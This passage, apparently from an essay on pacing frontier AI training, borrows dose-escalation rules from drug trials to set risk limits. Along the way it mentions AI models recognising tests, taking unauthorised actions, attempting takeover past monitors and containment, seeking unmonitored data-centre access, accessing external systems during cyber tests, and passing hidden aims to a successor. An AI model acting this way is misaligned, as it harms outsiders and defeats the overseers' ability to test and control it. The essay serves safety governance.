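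Testers can run many more tasks than a company can run training steps, but they need a great many to show that a harm is rare. By the rule of three, showing that a model does something in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks takes about 30,000 independent tasks with no cases. With the same overlap between tasks as in case one, that becomes 90,000. If the model also recognised nine tenths of the tasks as tests, testers would need 900,000 to get 90,000 that it didn't recognise. Even at a rate of 1 in 10,000, a model that handled a million tasks a day could do the harmful thing 100 times a day.

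A safety argument can reach a lower risk estimate by splitting a catastrophe into stages. Suppose a model attempts a takeover in 1 of 100 situations, the monitor misses 1 attempt in 100, and the containment fails 1 time in 100. If these failures are independent, the risk is 1 in 1,000,000 per situation. If every model that can fool the monitor can also break the containment, the risk is 1 in 10,000. The strength of the argument therefore depends on the evidence that one flaw can't defeat several safeguards.

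OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It admits that these safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings its own complexity.

Small risks also add up. A company that accepts a 1 percent risk at each of 12 steps accepts about 11 percent in total (1 − 0.99^12). If it halved the size of its steps and kept the same allowance for each, it would take 24 steps and accept about 21 percent. A fixed allowance per step therefore lets a company that takes smaller steps accept more total risk than one that takes larger ones. Setting a total first and dividing it among the steps makes more sense. Keeping the total for 12 steps to 1 percent would allow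 about 0.08 percent for each.

### One percent a month

The AI Futures Project's example of a limit, a 1 percent risk of existential catastrophe per company per month, has the same problem, because a monthly rate doesn't fix the total risk. The group supposed that AI would take 1.5 years at full speed to go from fully automating coding to outperforming top experts at nearly all intellectual work, with a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Regulation might reduce that chance to around 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Assuming three leading companies, the group arrived at an average of roughly 1 percent per company per month.

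A limit of 1 percent per company per month keeps the total risk near 40 percent if the period lasts 18 months. Three companies would accumulate 54 company-months of risk, and 1 − 0.99^54 is 42 percent. But slowing down should make the period longer. Over 30 months, the same limit would allow a total risk of 60 percent, and holding the total to 40 percent would require a limit of about 0.6 percent a month. The group describes its inputs as highly uncertain. It would also set the maximum monthly risk above the average, because the early months would probably carry less risk than the later ones.

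The target rate in a drug trial is supposed to reflect the harm that patients would accept for the sake of treatment, whereas this 1 percent limit reflects what the group thinks the United States could achieve on its own. The group would tighten the limit if China adopted similar rules and relax it if China sped up. That may be a realistic way to set a limit, but it doesn't make the limit acceptable to the people at risk.

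The group itself calls the limit enormously high and compares it with the US aviation regulator's limit on catastrophic failure conditions, a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour. Spread evenly over a month, a 1 percent risk is about 1 in 73,000 per hour, roughly 14,000 times the aviation limit. The comparison is rough, because thousands of aircraft fly at once and there are only a few leading AI companies. However, an air crash kills at most hundreds of people, while the AI limit concerns permanent human disempowerment or extinction.

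The group expects even 1 percent to be hard to meet. It suggests that companies may need plans for specific surprises, such as a training run that produces a more capable model than expected, or a model caught trying to gain unmonitored access to a data centre.

### Smaller steps after a warning

Accelerated titration takes large steps until the first moderate side effects appear, then takes smaller steps. In case one, the company could quadruple compute at each step until the rate of unauthorised actions passed 1 percent, a third of its limit, or until one of those actions affected somebody outside the test. After that it would only double compute. Model C has passed 1 percent, so the next model would get 32 units, with an expected rate of 2.3 percent. The company would then have one more result before deciding whether to go to 64 units, where it expects to exceed the limit.

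Smaller steps mean more rounds of testing. Going from 16 to 64 units takes one round with a fourfold step, two with doubling and five with 40 percent steps. At four weeks a round, that is 4, 8 or 20 weeks. Anthropic found that testing every three months led its teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones, and in 2024 it extended that interval to six months. A company that takes smaller steps without hiring more testers may learn less from each step.

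Forethought's research note *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) applies the idea of an early warning to a different harm. It treats AI that triples a company's pace of software progress as extremely dangerous. The early warning is a doubling of the pace, at which point a company would pause unless it already had strong protections, such as security good enough to keep out a hostile state. If the compute needed to train a model of a given ability normally halves every year, it would fall eightfold in 18 months at double the pace and in 12 months at triple the pace.

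This warning takes 18 months to confirm, so if AI research sped up suddenly, a company might pass the danger level first. Forethought therefore allows a shorter test, one year's progress in six months, when AI is very likely to be the cause. It also proposes separately testing whether a model can do research tasks on its own. For example, a company might argue that a model that can't do five out of ten such tasks won't speed up progress much.

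In August 2026, OpenAI responded to a warning by holding back its largest planned run and tightening its controls. An unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cyber tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI also kept many other training and testing jobs on hold until they met stricter security rules, and moved safety and alignment work to the secure systems first.

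A month later, OpenAI published guidelines for stopping a run. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, explains that training should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time. Before a run starts or continues, somebody outside the team must write a report looking for flaws in the safety argument, and each senior reviewer can veto the run. Triggers like these are easier to obey if people agree on them before they have a valuable run to protect. They don't specify how large the next step should be once training resumes.

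The table matches each type of harm to a rule.

| Type of harm | Available evidence | Suitable rule | How to express the accepted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and reversible, such as misuse of a file | Counts from many tasks | Interval table, or a curve with an overdose cap and a maximum step | Rate per task |
| Serious, with milder versions that come first | A few incidents and near misses | Large steps, then small ones after a first warning | Number of incidents that triggers a pause |
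| Faster AI research | Measured pace of progress | Pause at a warning level well below the danger level | Multiple of the normal pace |
| Catastrophe never yet observed | Arguments, tests of safeguards, milder incidents | Gate that requires an independently reviewed safety argument | Total over all steps |

### Who sets the exchange rate

All these rules limit harm but leave out the larger model's benefits, which a benefit-harm design such as EffTox would include. Suppose that in case one, doubling compute would add 5 points to a capability score and 6.6 expected unauthorised actions per 1,000 tasks, while a fourfold step would add 10 points and 16 actions. If a point of capability is worth 1.5 extra unauthorised actions per 1,000 tasks, doubling is better, with a net value of 0.9 compared with −1 for the fourfold step. If a point is worth 2, the fourfold step is better, with a net value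 of 4 compared with 3.4 for doubling.

Companies currently set this exchange rate mostly themselves. Anthropic's policy requires the company to explain whether its models' benefits justify their risks. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway. OpenAI's guidelines give the veto to the company's own research and safety leaders.

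These people may well understand the risks better than anyone. But they also stand to gain from the next model, while any outsiders it harms never agreed to the risk. For frequent, minor harms, a company could ask its customers and the outsiders most exposed to its agents what trade they would accept. For a catastrophe that would affect everyone, a government has a better claim to decide, although it too may want the most capable model first. Whoever decides should publish the exchange rate before the tests.

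### Simple rules or models under competition

A company that follows a strict rule on its own may let a careless rival take the lead. Anthropic gave this as its reason for rewriting its policy, and some of its commitments now depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic is clearly the only company with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will at least match their precautions. If its competitors are close behind and careless, it promises only to consider a pause seriously.

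Forethought would similarly let a company break its own speed limit to avoid falling behind a "demonstrably less cautious competitor". But two rivals may each think this of the other, in which case both would be free to break their limits.

The best argument for simple rules is that outsiders can audit them. Two companies can agree on a maximum multiple of compute and let inspectors check it, but they might never agree on a prior. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that companies could game a limit on loss, but less easily than a promise to write a convincing safety case. Compute limits also leave less room for bias than risk assessments do.

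The strongest objection to an easily checked rule is that it may control the wrong thing, since algorithms keep improving while a limit holds back the models. Simple numerical limits can also be unfair. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that an unadjusted limit on loss per token would stop Anthropic sooner than OpenAI because their tokenizers differ, and Anthropic would have to argue for the correction.

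Limits based on estimated risk can give a company reason to work more safely as well as more slowly. Suppose a company catches a model trying to give its successor the same hidden aims. The company could go on using that model under a compute limit, but under a risk limit it would have good reason to withdraw it or switch to a safer method that needed ten times the compute. But in case two the answer depended almost entirely on the prior, and a company under pressure from rivals will be tempted to choose an optimistic one. The AI Futures Project would reduce this problem by averaging the estimates of several outside assessors, with the same weights for every company. That helps if the assessors err in different directions, but not if they all rely on the same misleading tests.

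Developers can combine the two kinds of rule. Clinical teams often use a curve to choose the dose and a fixed rule to avoid skipping levels. An AI company could likewise limit every step to a fourfold increase, whatever its forecast, and use an overdose cap to choose a step within that limit. In case one, it would take the 2.2-fold step. With counts of 4, 8 and 2, where the curve is flat, it could take at most a fourfold step. Inspectors could check that the company stayed within the maximum without trusting its forecast. Amodei's proposals for legislation also combine the two approaches, since the principles listed in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) include both risk assessments and a speed limit. The maximum would still be a matter of judgement, because nobody has shown that a fourfold step is safer than a tenfold one or that a twofold step is safe enough.
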